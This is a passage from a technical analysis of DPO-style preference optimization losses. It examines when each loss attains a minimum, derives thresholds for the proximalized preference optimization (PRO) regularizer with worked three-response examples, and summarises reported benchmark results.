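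The two constraints have very different effects on a language model. Suppose both responses start with a probability of $10^{-30}$. The identity constraint lets the probability of $y_w$ at most double, so enforcing it exactly would hardly change the model's replies to that prompt, except through parameters that the pair shares with other responses. The full forward KL has the same effect with free scores. The logarithmic constraint lets the probability of $y_w$ approach 1 while that of $y_l$ falls to $10^{-60}$.

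In practice Asadi and colleagues replace the constraint with a penalty. For the logarithm, they add

$$\lambda\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} + \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)^2$$

to the DPO loss. They use $\lambda = 0.0002$, which has almost no influence on the small example: the limit moves to about (0.998, 0.002, 0). It has much more influence on long responses. Lan and colleagues give a pair of correct answers to an arithmetic question whose log-probabilities fell from −14.3 to −121.5 and from −43.4 to −443.2 under DPO. If the starting model is the reference, the two log-ratios add up to −507 and the penalty is about 51, far above any DPO loss that training on such a pair would produce.

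C2-DPO can attain its minimum if something else makes the gap finite. Asadi and colleagues note that their penalty can be added to other losses of the same family, including DPO with smoothed labels. With an assumed error rate of 1/4, smoothing makes $y_w$ three times as probable as $y_l$. The identity constraint then gives (1/2, 1/6, 1/3), and the logarithmic constraint gives (0.577, 0.192, 0.231). A softmax policy can attain both.

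The table collects the results for the single label at $\beta = 1$.

| Method | Minimum attained? | Policy attained or approached |
|---|---|---|
| Full forward KL, $\gamma = 1$ | Yes | (0.533, 0.133, 0.333) |
| KL estimated on the pair, $g = 0.1$ | No | (0.917, 0.083, 0) |
| Supervised term, any weight | No | (1, 0, 0) |
| DPO-Positive | No | $(p, 0, 1-p)$ for any $p > 0$ |
| Bounded-DPO | No | (1, 0, 0) |
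| MaPPO, $0 < \Delta < 1$ | No | $(p, 0, 1-p)$ for any $p > 0$ |
| Cal-DPO | Yes | (0.62, 0.18, 0.20) |
| C2-DPO, exact identity constraint | No | (2/3, 0, 1/3) |
| C2-DPO, exact logarithmic constraint | No | (0.873, 0.127, 0) |

The two methods that attain a minimum would behave differently if we added a fourth response without labels. The full forward KL would fix the probability of each unlabelled response, while Cal-DPO would fix only their total, so its loss would be the same however the policy divided that total between them. This difference matters for language models because almost every response is unlabelled.

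### Experiments

Cho and colleagues tested the limiting behaviour by training a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for 100 passes over 1% of the UltraFeedback data. DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected responses. With the supervised term, the probability of the preferred responses approached 100% and that of the rejected ones approached 0%, but the policy moved far from the reference model, as the limit (1, 0, 0) would suggest. DPO-Positive and Bounded-DPO also made the preferred responses more likely and the rejected ones less likely, and they stayed closer to the reference model. DPO-Positive did better here than its loss guarantees. In a smaller test with four prompts and four possible responses to each, however, both DPO-Positive and DPO raised the probability of some unlabelled responses.

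They then compared the methods on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. Higher scores are better on both.

| Method | IFEval, 0.5B model | IFEval, 7B model | GSM8K, 0.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 25.25 | 72.73 | 27.45 |
| DPO with supervised term | 25.95 | 73.53 | 26.91 |
| DPO-Positive | 26.46 | 72.46 | 29.04 |
| Bounded-DPO | 27.15 | 74.28 | 29.95 |

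Bounded-DPO came first each time, but the margins are small. The researchers ran each configuration only once. IFEval has 541 test items, so the standard error of a single accuracy is close to two percentage points. The order of the other methods also changes from column to column.

Lan and colleagues report larger gains. Replacing DPO with MaPPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of open-ended instructions, from 18.2% to 30.6%, and the score on the harder Arena-Hard from 14.2 to 18.4. In their arithmetic example, MaPPO raised the log-probability of the preferred answer slightly, from −14.3 to −10.4, whereas DPO cut it to −121.5. The gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers was still almost as wide with MaPPO (311) as with DPO (322). MaPPO also uses reward scores that DPO does not use, so the change in the loss may not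 account for the whole gain.

Pessimistic DPO has stronger support from theory than from experiments, since it did no better than reward-model distillation in the length-bias tests by Fisch and colleagues.

Asadi and colleagues trained Zephyr-7B on UltraFeedback with four versions of C2-DPO, combining each constraint with a squared or an absolute penalty. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the responses with DPO's on 200 held-out prompts, over ten random seeds. All four versions beat DPO, and the logarithmic ones did best, although the researchers had not tuned $\lambda$ for each version. The logarithmic versions also scored higher than Cal-DPO, SPPO and DPO-Positive on MT-Bench, a multi-turn conversation test judged by GPT-4. Cal-DPO attains a minimum in the running example and logarithmic C2-DPO does not, so whether a method attains a minimum does not predict this ranking. All these runs stopped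 long before any limit, and the penalty's effect during training seems to have mattered more than whether a minimum exists.

An earlier version of the paper, which calls the method C-3DPO, reports results that complicate the aim of all these repairs. Raising the probability of the preferred response did not always produce the best model. The best results usually came when some responses outside the data gained probability.

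## Splitting the loss into a preference term and a regularizer

Most of the repairs in the previous section add something to the DPO loss. Guo and colleagues instead split the existing loss into a preference term and a regularizer, and find that ordinary DPO computes the regularizer on too few responses. Computing it on all responses determines their absolute probabilities. It also gives the loss a minimum, but only if the regularizer has enough weight.

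### One comparison in two parts

Take a single pair with preference gap $d$, and suppose judges prefer the first response with probability $p$. With $\ell(d) = \log(1+e^{-d})$, the pair contributes $p\,\ell(d) + (1-p)\,\ell(-d)$ to the population loss. Since $\ell(-d) - \ell(d) = d$, this equals

$$-\left(p - \tfrac12\right)d \;+\; \tfrac12\big[\ell(d) + \ell(-d)\big].$$

The judges' opinion appears only in the first part, which is a straight line in the gap. The second part contains no $p$. Subtracting its lowest value, $\log 2$, leaves

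$$R(d) = \tfrac12\big[\ell(d) + \ell(-d)\big] - \log 2,$$

which is the KL divergence from a fair coin toss to $\sigma(d)$, the preference probability that the policy implies. $R(d)$ is zero at a gap of zero, has the same value for $d$ and $-d$, and grows like $|d|/2$ once the gap is wide. It therefore pulls the policy back towards the reference model, where every gap is zero.

The slope of $R$ is $\sigma(d) - \tfrac12$, which lies between −1/2 and 1/2. If judges prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability 3/4, the straight line falls with a slope of 1/4, and the two slopes cancel at a gap of $\log 3$. If every label favours $y_w$, the line falls with a slope of 1/2. The slope of $R$ approaches 1/2 as the gap widens but never reaches it, so the regularizer is too weak to stop the gap from growing, and DPO has no minimum on a single label.

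### The preference score

Theorem 3.1 of Guo and colleagues applies this split to all pairs at once. It assumes that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from a distribution $\mu$. Number the responses to one prompt, and let $\mu_i$ be the probability of drawing response $i$ and $r_i$ its implicit reward. The straight-line parts of all the comparisons add up to

$$-\sum_{i<j} \mu_i \mu_j \left(p_{ij} - \tfrac12\right)(r_i - r_j).$$

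Each reward $r_i$ occurs once for every opponent $j$, and because $p_{ji} - \tfrac12 = -(p_{ij} - \tfrac12)$, the sign always comes out the same way. Collecting these terms gives $-\sum_i \mu_i s_i r_i$, where

$$s_i = \sum_j \mu_j\, p_{ij} - \tfrac12$$

is the preference score of response $i$. It is the probability that the response beats a random opponent, minus one half. A response drawn against itself counts as a toss-up.

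Since $r_i = \beta \log \pi_i - \beta \log \pi_{\text{ref},i}$, the reference model contributes only a constant to this sum, and constants have no gradient. The population loss therefore has the same gradient as

$$-\beta \sum_i \mu_i\, s_i \log \pi_i \;+\; \tfrac12 \sum_{i,j} \mu_i \mu_j\, R(r_i - r_j).$$

The preference term on the left treats each response separately. It raises the log-probability of responses that win more than half their comparisons and lowers it for those that win fewer. The regularizer on the right doesn't depend on the preference labels and keeps the implicit rewards of all responses close to one another.

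In the running example, if all three responses are sampled equally often, the scores are 0.117 for $y_w$, −0.139 for $y_l$ and 0.022 for $y_u$. The scores weighted by $\mu$ always add up to zero, because whenever one response wins a comparison, another loses it.

The win rate inside the score is known in voting theory as the Borda count. According to *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), Bradley-Terry reward learning implicitly ranks responses by their Borda counts, given unlimited comparisons and a sufficiently flexible reward function. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves a similar result for a loss that includes a squared penalty on the rewards. The penalty ensures that the loss has exactly one minimum. Without it, the proof has to assume that a minimum exists.

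The ranking doesn't always agree with the majority. Suppose 55% of judges rank three responses A, B, C from best to worst, and 45% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others. But everyone prefers B to C, so if the three responses are weighted equally, B wins 65% of its comparisons and A only 53%, counting a response's comparison with itself as half a win. Without C, A would have the higher score. A response's preference score therefore depends on which responses it is compared with in the data.

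### Estimating the two parts separately

With one label, in which $y_w$ beats $y_l$, the data give each of these responses a weight of 1/2 and $y_u$ a weight of 0. The estimated win rate of $y_w$ is the average of 1/2 against itself and 1 against $y_l$, which is 3/4. Its score is 1/4, and the score of $y_l$ is −1/4. With $d = r_w - r_l$, the preference term is

$$-\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14\, r_w + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac14\, r_l = -\tfrac18\, d.$$

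If we estimate the regularizer from the same data, only the pair of $y_w$ and $y_l$ contributes, and its weight is $\tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12 = \tfrac14$. The total is

$$\tfrac14 R(d) - \tfrac18 d = \tfrac14\big[\ell(d) - \log 2\big],$$

which is the ordinary DPO loss apart from a constant and a factor of 1/4. (The factor comes from the independent draws, which select $y_w$ and then $y_l$ only a quarter of the time.)

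Estimating both terms on the labelled pairs therefore gives DPO again. But only the preference term needs labels. The regularizer $R(r_w - r_u)$ depends only on the policy and the reference model, so it can be computed without anyone comparing $y_u$ with $y_w$. According to Guo and colleagues, DPO's implicit simplification of this regularizer is the root cause of likelihood underdetermination.

They keep the estimated preference term and restore the full regularizer, to which they attach an adjustable weight $\alpha > 0$. If each response in the example has a weight of 1/3 in the regularizer, the new loss is

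$$\mathcal{L}_\alpha = -\tfrac18 (r_w - r_l) + \tfrac{\alpha}{9}\big[R(r_w - r_l) + R(r_w - r_u) + R(r_u - r_l)\big].$$

The policies (0.9, 0.09, 0.01) and (0.009, 0.0009, 0.9901), in the order $y_w$, $y_l$, $y_u$, have the same DPO loss but different losses under the new objective. At $\alpha = 9/4$ and $\beta = 1$, their new losses are 0.37 and 0.97. The reference model has a lower loss than either, at 0.

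### What a minimizer looks like

Theorem 3.2 and Corollary 3.3 of Guo and colleagues describe the policy that minimizes the new loss, if there is one. Under this policy, all unlabelled responses have the same ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, the preferred response has a higher ratio, and the rejected response has a lower one.

The result follows from the slopes. At a minimum, the slope of the loss with respect to each reward must be zero. Let $\hat\mu_i$ and $\hat s_i$ be the weight and score estimated from the labels, while $\mu_i$ remains the weight in the full regularizer. Every response must then satisfy

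$$\alpha\, G(r_i) = \frac{\hat\mu_i\, \hat s_i}{\mu_i}, \qquad G(r) = \sum_j \mu_j \left[\sigma(r - r_j) - \tfrac12\right].$$

The function $G$ is the same for all responses and strictly increasing in $r$. For every unlabelled response, the right-hand side is zero, so the reward must be the one value where $G$ is zero. All unlabelled responses therefore have the same implicit reward and the same ratio to the reference model. The right-hand side is positive for $y_w$, so its reward is above this value, and negative for $y_l$, so its reward is below it.

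There is at most one such policy, for the same reason as with the population loss when the data cover every pair. The full regularizer gives positive weight to all pairs and is strictly convex in every gap. It therefore supplies the comparisons that the dataset lacks by linking each labelled response to every other response.

The common ratio usually isn't 1. In the example, with $\alpha = 9/4$ and $\beta = 1$, the minimizer is (0.592, 0.130, 0.278), so the unlabelled response keeps 83% of its reference probability of 1/3. Pessimistic DPO with the full forward KL would leave that probability unchanged.

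The ordering also rules out likelihood displacement at the minimum when there is one preferred and one rejected response. The ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ always averages 1 over responses drawn from the reference model. The highest ratio, which belongs to $y_w$, must therefore exceed 1, so $y_w$ ends with more probability than it had under the reference model. By the same argument, $y_l$ ends with less. The probability of $y_w$ might still dip during training, because the theorem describes only the minimizer.

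When a prompt has several labels, a response's wins and losses offset each other. If A beats B and B beats C, B's one win and one loss give it a net weight of zero in the preference term, so its ratio is the same as that of an unlabeled response. In the three-way cycle, where C also beats A, all the weights are zero and the minimizer is the reference model.

The new loss also avoids an objection that Fisch and colleagues raised against identity preference optimization. Under that method, if the data has the labels A over B and B over C, adding the label A over C reduces A's lead over C. Suppose we use the new loss, average its preference term over the labels, and set $\alpha = 9/4$ with regularizer weights of 1/3. The first two labels put A ahead of C by an implicit reward of 0.69, and adding the third raises the lead to 0.94. The lead grows because the preference term's effect on each response's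 reward depends on that response's net wins, and the loss sets no target for individual pairs.

### Why the minimum may still be missing

Theorem 3.2 and Corollary 3.3 hold only if an optimal policy exists. One may not exist, because the preference term contains $\tfrac{\beta}{8} \log \pi(y_l)$, which goes to $-\infty$ as $\pi(y_l)$ goes to zero. Only the regularizer can offset this decrease, and it also grows only in proportion to the gaps, at a rate that depends on $\alpha$.

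The table shows what happens in the example as the gap between $y_w$ and $y_l$ widens. The implicit reward of $y_u$ stays halfway between those of the other two, which minimizes the regularizer. All losses are relative to the reference model, and the DPO loss includes the factor of 1/4 from above.

| Preference gap | DPO | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 9/8$ | $\alpha = 9/4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
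| 2 | −0.142 | −0.175 | −0.166 | −0.081 |
| 4 | −0.169 | −0.256 | −0.226 | 0.048 |
| 10 | −0.173 | −0.368 | −0.258 | 0.734 |
| 20 | −0.173 | −0.509 | −0.260 | 1.980 |
| 40 | −0.173 | −0.787 | −0.260 | 4.480 |

At $\alpha = 1$, the full regularizer has the same weight as in the population loss. The result is worse than DPO because the loss decreases without bound, whereas DPO's loss levels off. This happens because the single label concentrates the whole preference term on two responses, while the regularizer spreads its weight over three. Restoring the regularizer therefore determines the absolute probabilities in principle, but it can leave the loss with no lower bound.

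### The exact threshold in the example

For this three-response example, an elementary calculation of how fast the preference term and the regularizer grow gives the exact threshold on $\alpha$. Guo and colleagues' condition is sufficient but not exact here.

When the gaps are very wide, $R(d)$ is about $|d|/2$, so the loss is approximately

$$-\tfrac18 (r_w - r_l) + \tfrac{\alpha}{18}\big[\,|r_w - r_l| + |r_w - r_u| + |r_u - r_l|\,\big].$$

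Let $D$ be the distance between the highest and lowest of three numbers on a line. The three pairwise distances add up to $2D$, so the regularizer grows like $\alpha D/9$. The preference term can fall by at most $D/8$, which happens when $y_w$ is highest and $y_l$ is lowest. If $\alpha/9 > 1/8$, the loss goes to infinity in every direction that changes the policy, so it attains a minimum.

If $\alpha < 9/8$, the loss has no lower bound. At $\alpha = 9/8$, the linear parts cancel along the path in the table and leave only terms of the form $\log(1+e^{-|d|})$. These terms fall towards zero as the gaps widen, so the loss approaches its infimum of −0.260 without reaching it. A minimum therefore exists exactly when $\alpha > 9/8$.

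This threshold depends on the factor of 1/4. If we gave the label its full weight, as in the usual DPO loss, and left the regularizer unchanged, the threshold would be four times as high. It doesn't depend on $\beta$ or on the reference model, because both enter the loss only through the implicit rewards.

Above the threshold, the minimizer solves $\sigma(d/2) + \sigma(d) - 1 = 9/(8\alpha)$, where $d$ is the gap between $y_w$ and $y_l$. At $\beta = 1$ this gives the following policies.

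| $\alpha$ | $\pi(y_w)$ | $\pi(y_l)$ | $\pi(y_u)$ | $\pi(y_w)/\pi(y_l)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.902 | 0.009 | 0.089 | 102 |
| 1.5 | 0.769 | 0.045 | 0.186 | 17 |
| 2.25 | 0.592 | 0.130 | 0.278 | 4.5 |
| 4.5 | 0.452 | 0.228 | 0.321 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.385 | 0.284 | 0.331 | 1.4 |

The weight $\alpha$ plays much the same role as the assumed error rate in label smoothing. If we kept the regularizer on the labelled pair alone and only raised its weight, the result would be label smoothing with an error rate of $(\alpha - 1)/(2\alpha)$. As with the error rate, we cannot determine the right value of $\alpha$ from one label. If judges prefer $y_w$ three times out of four, $\alpha$ should be about 2.93, which gives (0.523, 0.174, 0.302), close to the reward objective's solution of (1/2, 1/6, 1/3). A minimum can also be extreme when $\beta$ is small. At $\alpha = 9/4$ and $\beta = 0.1$, $y_w$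 is about 3.7 million times as probable as $y_l$.

### Lemma 1 and Theorem 4.2

Guo and colleagues argue the general case by contradiction. By Lemma 1, a loss with no minimizer keeps falling along some sequence of policies that approaches the boundary.

We can see why by choosing a sequence of policies whose losses approach the infimum. With finitely many responses, the set of all probability distributions is closed and bounded, so a subsequence of these policies converges to a limit. If the limit gave every response a positive probability, the loss would be continuous there and the limit would be a minimizer. Since there is no minimizer, the limit must lie on the boundary, where at least one response has zero probability.

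Theorem 4.2 shows that a large enough $\alpha$ makes such a sequence impossible. Along the sequence, at least one response's probability goes to zero, but not all of them can, because the limiting probabilities still sum to one. The log-probability gap between a response that vanishes and one that doesn't therefore becomes infinite. The preference term can fall only in proportion to the logarithms of the vanishing probabilities, while the regularizer rises in proportion to $\alpha$ times the same logarithms. Once $\alpha$ is above a finite threshold, the rise outweighs the fall and the loss goes to infinity, which contradicts Lemma 1's requirement that the loss keep falling.

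The theorem gives a sufficient threshold for $\alpha$, so a minimum may also exist at smaller values. When several probabilities vanish together, the gaps among those responses may stay finite, so only their comparisons with the remaining responses are certain to make the regularizer grow. In the example, if only $y_l$ vanishes, the remaining responses have a weight of 2/3, and the bound in the proof is 9/4. If $y_u$ also vanishes, only $y_w$ remains, with a weight of 1/3, and the bound is 9/2. The exact threshold is 9/8, half the lower of these bounds. This slack matters when choosing $\alpha$, because a larger $\alpha$ keeps the policy closer to the reference model. At $\alpha = 9/2$, the preferred response is only twice as probable as the rejected one.

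### More labels and more responses

The growth-rate comparison extends to any finite dataset in which each response has its own free parameter. Divide the responses into an upper group $U$ and a lower group $V$, and widen all the gaps between them by the same amount $t$. The preference term falls by $t$ times the total of $\hat\mu_i \hat s_i$ over $U$, and the regularizer eventually rises by $\tfrac{\alpha}{2}\mu(U)\mu(V)\,t$, where $\mu(U)$ and $\mu(V)$ are the total weights of the groups. The loss has a minimum exactly when, for every such division,

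$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\,\mu(U)\,\mu(V) > \sum_{i \in U} \hat\mu_i\, \hat s_i.$$

Checking these divisions is enough because any other way of sending rewards to infinity combines them, and their growth rates add.

Ford's condition for the Bradley-Terry model also considers every division into two groups, but it requires each group to have beaten the other at least once. Here the labels between two groups may all favor the same group, because the regularizer counteracts them as opposing labels do in DPO.

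As with DPO, if a minimum exists with free parameters, it also exists for log-linear policies with shared parameters. The common ratio may not hold, because the model may be unable to change the logits of the labelled responses without changing those of some unlabelled ones. A neural network may still approach the lowest loss without reaching it, as under pessimistic DPO.

A single label never gives a minimum at $\alpha = 1$, however we distribute the regularizer's weight. Separating $y_l$ from everything else requires

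$$\alpha > \frac{1}{4\,\mu_l\,(1 - \mu_l)},$$

and the right-hand side is at least 1, since $\mu_l(1-\mu_l)$ cannot exceed 1/4. The same requirement applies to $y_w$, and the larger of the two values is the threshold. It equals 1 only when $y_w$ and $y_l$ each have half the weight, which is DPO's own choice and leaves nothing for $y_u$.

If the weight is spread evenly over $N$ responses, the threshold is $N^2/(4(N-1))$, which is 9/8 for three responses, about 25 for a hundred and roughly $N/4$ for large $N$. There are roughly $10^{47}$ possible ten-token responses, so $\alpha$ would have to be at least $2.5 \times 10^{46}$. Weighting responses by a language model's probabilities doesn't help much, because a labelled response with a probability of $10^{-30}$ would still require an $\alpha$ of about $2.5 \times 10^{29}$.

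The full regularizer is therefore useful in theory but unusable as written for a language model, even if it were possible to sum over every pair of responses. A practical version has to give the labelled responses a substantial share of the weight and still leave some for all the others. Guo and colleagues do this by treating all the unlabelled responses as a single response.

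## Proximalized preference optimization, its guarantee and its tests

The full regularizer compares every possible response with every other one, which for ten-token responses means roughly $10^{94}$ pairs, too many to compute. Guo and colleagues therefore use a single "hyper response" to stand in for all the unlabelled ones, and they call the resulting method proximalized preference optimization (PRO).

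### One response in place of all the others

For a prompt with one labelled pair, the hyper response $H$ is the set of all responses except $y_w$ and $y_l$. Its probability is whatever the pair leaves over,

$$\pi(H) = 1 - \pi(y_w) - \pi(y_l),$$

and its implicit reward is

$$r_H = \beta \log \frac{1 - \pi(y_w) - \pi(y_l)}{1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}.$$

DPO already computes all four probabilities on the right-hand side, so the new term needs no extra samples and no sum over responses. The regularizer now compares only three pairs: $y_w$ with $y_l$, $y_w$ with $H$, and $y_l$ with $H$.

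Guo and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that this grouping gives the labelled responses and the group as a whole the same probabilities as the full regularizer does, provided the group carries the same total weight as its members did. This holds because the full regularizer gives every unlabelled response the same ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ at the minimum. The group then has that ratio too, and comparing $y_w$ with the group adds the same penalty as comparing it with each member in turn.

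The grouped loss does not determine how probability is divided among the responses in the group. This doesn't matter in the running example, where $y_u$ is the only member. But suppose there is a fourth response, $y_v$, which is gibberish, and the reference model gives each of the four a probability of 1/4. With the settings solved below, the minimum puts 0.463 on $y_w$, 0.102 on $y_l$ and 0.435 on $y_u$ and $y_v$ together. The full regularizer would split the 0.435 equally, but the grouped loss is the same for every split, including one that gives all of it to $y_v$.

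This is still an improvement on DPO, whose loss would allow nearly all the probability to go to the gibberish. But in a language model the group contains almost all the probability. If $y_w$ and $y_l$ each have a reference probability of $10^{-30}$, fixing the group's total barely constrains what the model will write. In that case, the hyper response serves as a fixed point of comparison for the two labelled responses, so they can no longer lose probability together without raising the loss.

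### Half a vote each way

Let $\eta$ be the share of the regularizer's weight that goes to the labelled responses, divided equally between $y_w$ and $y_l$. The hyper response gets the remaining $1-\eta$. With $d = r_w - r_l$, the loss for one label is then

$$-\tfrac18\, d + \alpha\left[\tfrac{\eta^2}{4} R(d) + \tfrac{\eta(1-\eta)}{2}\big(R(r_w - r_H) + R(r_l - r_H)\big)\right].$$

Theorem 4.3 states that this loss has a minimum if $\alpha \ge 1/\eta^2$.

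At $\alpha = 1/\eta^2$, the coefficient of $R(d)$ is exactly 1/4, which is the amount that turns the first two terms back into the ordinary DPO loss. What remains are the two comparisons with $H$. Apart from a constant, each $R$ is

$$\tfrac12\,\ell(r_i - r_H) + \tfrac12\,\ell(r_H - r_i), \qquad \ell(z) = \log(1 + e^{-z}),$$

which is the loss for a comparison in which half the judges choose the labelled response and half choose the group. PRO is therefore DPO with some invented data, in which each labelled response draws against everything unlabelled. These pseudo-labels express no opinion about quality. If $\alpha$ is larger than $1/\eta^2$, the surplus adds a tied comparison between $y_w$ and $y_l$ as well, and that is label smoothing.

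This form makes the theorem easy to check. The DPO part is bounded below, and if $r_w$ or $r_l$ moves arbitrarily far from $r_H$ in either direction, one of the tied comparisons sends the loss to infinity. We can therefore restrict the search to a closed and bounded region, so a minimum exists. In the graph of labels, each tie acts as a pair of opposite arrows between a labelled response and $H$, so every point can be reached from every other. This is Ford's condition, and it makes the minimum over the three probabilities unique.

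The bound in the theorem is not the exact threshold. For one label, the growth-rate comparison from the previous section gives

$$\alpha > \frac{1}{\eta(2-\eta)}.$$

At $\eta = 2/3$ the exact threshold is 9/8, while the theorem's value, $1/\eta^2$, is 9/4. At $\eta = 0.1$ the two values are about 5.3 and 100. Between them a minimum exists, but the loss can't be interpreted as DPO plus pseudo-labels because the surplus on the pair is negative.

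Neither value depends on how many responses there are, so a moderate $\alpha$ is enough for any prompt.

### The one-pair optimum

Take $\eta = 2/3$ and $\alpha = 9/4$, so that $y_w$, $y_l$ and $H$ each have a third of the weight. Let $t$ be the implicit reward of $y_w$ relative to the group. By symmetry the implicit reward of $y_l$ is $-t$, and the preference gap is $2t$. Setting the slope with respect to $r_w$ to zero gives

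$$\sigma(t) + \sigma(2t) = \tfrac32.$$

This is the balance of wins that Butler and Whelan describe for sports teams. On the left is the number of wins the model predicts for $y_w$ against $H$ and $y_l$. On the right is the number it has, one real win and half an invented one. With $x = e^t$, multiplying out the fractions turns the equation into

$$x^3 - x^2 - x - 3 = 0,$$

whose only real solution is $x \approx 2.13$. The modelled probability that a judge prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $x^2/(1+x^2)$, or about 82%. At $\beta = 1$ the three probabilities are in the proportions $x : 1/x : 1$, which gives a policy of about (0.59, 0.13, 0.28). This is the same policy that the full regularizer produced at $\alpha = 9/4$, as it should be with a single unlabelled response.

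The 82% comes from the settings, not from the judges, who prefer $y_w$ three times out of four in the example. The table below shows the optima for different values of $\eta$, with $\alpha = 1/\eta^2$ throughout. The last column shows the factor by which $y_w$ gains relative to the unlabelled group at $\beta = 0.1$.

| $\eta$ | $\alpha = 1/\eta^2$ | Modelled preference for $y_w$ | Policy at $\beta = 1$ | Gain at $\beta = 0.1$ |
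|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 55% | (0.37, 0.30, 0.33) | 2.7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 74% | (0.52, 0.18, 0.30) | 196 |
| 0.667 | 2.25 | 82% | (0.59, 0.13, 0.28) | about 1,900 |
| 0.9 | 1.23 | 94% | (0.75, 0.05, 0.20) | about 630,000 |
| 0.99 | 1.02 | 99% | (0.91, 0.01, 0.08) | about $2 \times 10^{10}$ |

As $\eta$ approaches 1, the weight on the pseudo-labels shrinks to zero and the optimum diverges, so in the limit there is no optimum, as with DPO. Setting $\eta$ to one half happens to suit these judges, but we could not have learned that from the single label.

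A finite optimum can also be far from the reference model. At $\eta = 2/3$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the policy in the example is about (0.9995, 0.0000003, 0.0005). Whether a factor of 1,900 is large depends on the response, though. Spread evenly over 100 tokens, it raises each token's probability by about 8%. A response that started with probability $10^{-30}$ would still be far too improbable ever to appear in a sample, so any visible change in the model's behaviour has to come from parameters that the labelled responses share with other responses.

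### How the pushes differ from DPO's

DPO's push on the two implicit rewards fades as the gap between them widens. PRO adds a pull towards the unlabelled group. The table compares the pushes on the two rewards for $\alpha = 9/4$ and $\eta = 2/3$, omitting the common factor of 1/4. A positive push raises the reward, and the first column gives the rewards relative to the group.

| Rewards of $y_w$ and $y_l$ | DPO on $y_w$ | PRO on $y_w$ | DPO on $y_l$ | PRO on $y_l$ |
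|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| 0.76 and −0.76 | 0.18 | 0 | −0.18 | 0 |
| 2 and −2 | 0.02 | −0.36 | −0.02 | 0.36 |
| −5 and −10 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.01 | 0.49 |

The last row is a case of likelihood displacement. DPO barely updates the policy here because the gap is already 5. PRO pushes the likelihood of $y_w$ back up as strongly as at the start of training. It also raises the likelihood of the rejected response, which has fallen further than the pseudo-labels allow.

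PRO does not prevent displacement at every moment of training. It pushes on two implicit rewards, but the network changes both through shared weights. The regularizer has zero slope at the reference model, so PRO's first step is in the same direction as DPO's, though its length may differ. If "No" loses probability as soon as DPO training begins, as in the one-number model of "No", "Never" and "Yes", it also does so under PRO. The regularizer then adds a force against this that grows as the preferred response loses probability.

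### The shortcut in the implementation

Guo and colleagues set the hyper response's implicit reward to zero instead of computing it in all the runs they report. This is a very good approximation for long responses. If the labelled pair has a probability of around $10^{-30}$ under both the policy and the reference model, the hyper response has a probability of almost 1 under both, so the logarithm of the ratio is almost 0.

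The guarantee no longer holds as stated, however. With $r_H = 0$, the loss is

$$\tfrac14\big[\ell(r_w - r_l) + R(r_w) + R(r_l)\big]$$

at $\eta = 2/3$ and $\alpha = 9/4$, up to a constant. It goes to infinity when either labelled response loses all its probability. It doesn't contain $\pi(H)$ at all, so it no longer resists when the unlabelled responses lose theirs. The lowest point is still at implicit rewards of 0.76 and −0.76, but these have become absolute targets, as in Cal-DPO, and a probability distribution may be unable to meet them. A softmax policy attains the minimum exactly when

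$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)\, x^{1/\beta} + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)\, x^{-1/\beta} < 1.$$

In the running example at $\beta = 1$, the two terms are 0.710 and 0.156, so a minimum exists. It is at (0.710, 0.156, 0.133), while the exact hyper response gave (0.592, 0.130, 0.278). The shortcut gets the ratio between $y_w$ and $y_l$ right but takes too much probability from $y_u$, because it treats $y_u$ as if it still had its reference probability.

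At $\beta = 0.1$ the first term would be about 642. The loss then keeps falling as the probability of $y_u$ goes to zero, and the policy approaches about (0.99999, 0.00001, 0) without reaching it. For these three responses the shortcut has a minimum only if $\beta$ is above 0.79, although by Theorem 4.3 one should exist for every $\beta$.

The failure matters for short answers, such as the one-token replies that Razin and colleagues studied. With a reference probability of 0.96 for $y_w$ and 0.01 for $y_l$, the shortcut has no minimum unless $\beta$ exceeds about 24. Computing $r_H$ exactly takes negligible compute in this case and gives an ordinary optimum of about (0.983, 0.002, 0.014) at $\beta = 1$. When both responses have a reference probability of $10^{-30}$, the shortcut has a minimum for any $\beta$ above about 0.011, so it is harmless at the usual value of 0.1.

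Appendix D of the paper, which describes the implementation, prints the pairwise loss without its leading minus sign. The first training step on the formula as printed would raise the probability of the rejected response and lower that of the preferred one. The omission is almost certainly a misprint, since the derivation requires the minus sign, but anyone who codes the method from the appendix will need to restore it. The appendix also multiplies the regularizer for binary feedback by $\beta$, unlike the main loss, so the same $\alpha$ gives a different regularization strength in the two formulas.

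### Feedback without pairs

The preference term requires only a score for each response, which can come from a comparison, a thumbs-up or a numerical rating. Guo and colleagues define versions of PRO for pairwise, binary and scalar feedback. In their published abstract, they present this extension as a consequence of the decomposition.

Theorem 4.3 does not cover the binary version, and a small example shows why the same bound would be too weak. With a labelled pair, every push on a rejected response has a matching push on a preferred one. Suppose instead that a prompt has a single response, marked undesired, with the lowest possible score of −1/2. The preference term then falls by 1/2 for each unit by which the response's implicit reward drops. The tied comparison with the hyper response eventually rises by $\tfrac12\alpha\eta(1-\eta)$, so a minimum exists only if

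$$\alpha > \frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}.$$

This is at least 4 for any $\eta$. At $\eta = 2/3$ it is 4.5, twice the value that suffices for a pair. Doubling $\alpha$ again to 9 gives a moderate optimum at $\beta = 1$, where the undesired response's probability relative to the rest is a third of what it was under the reference model.

### The experiments

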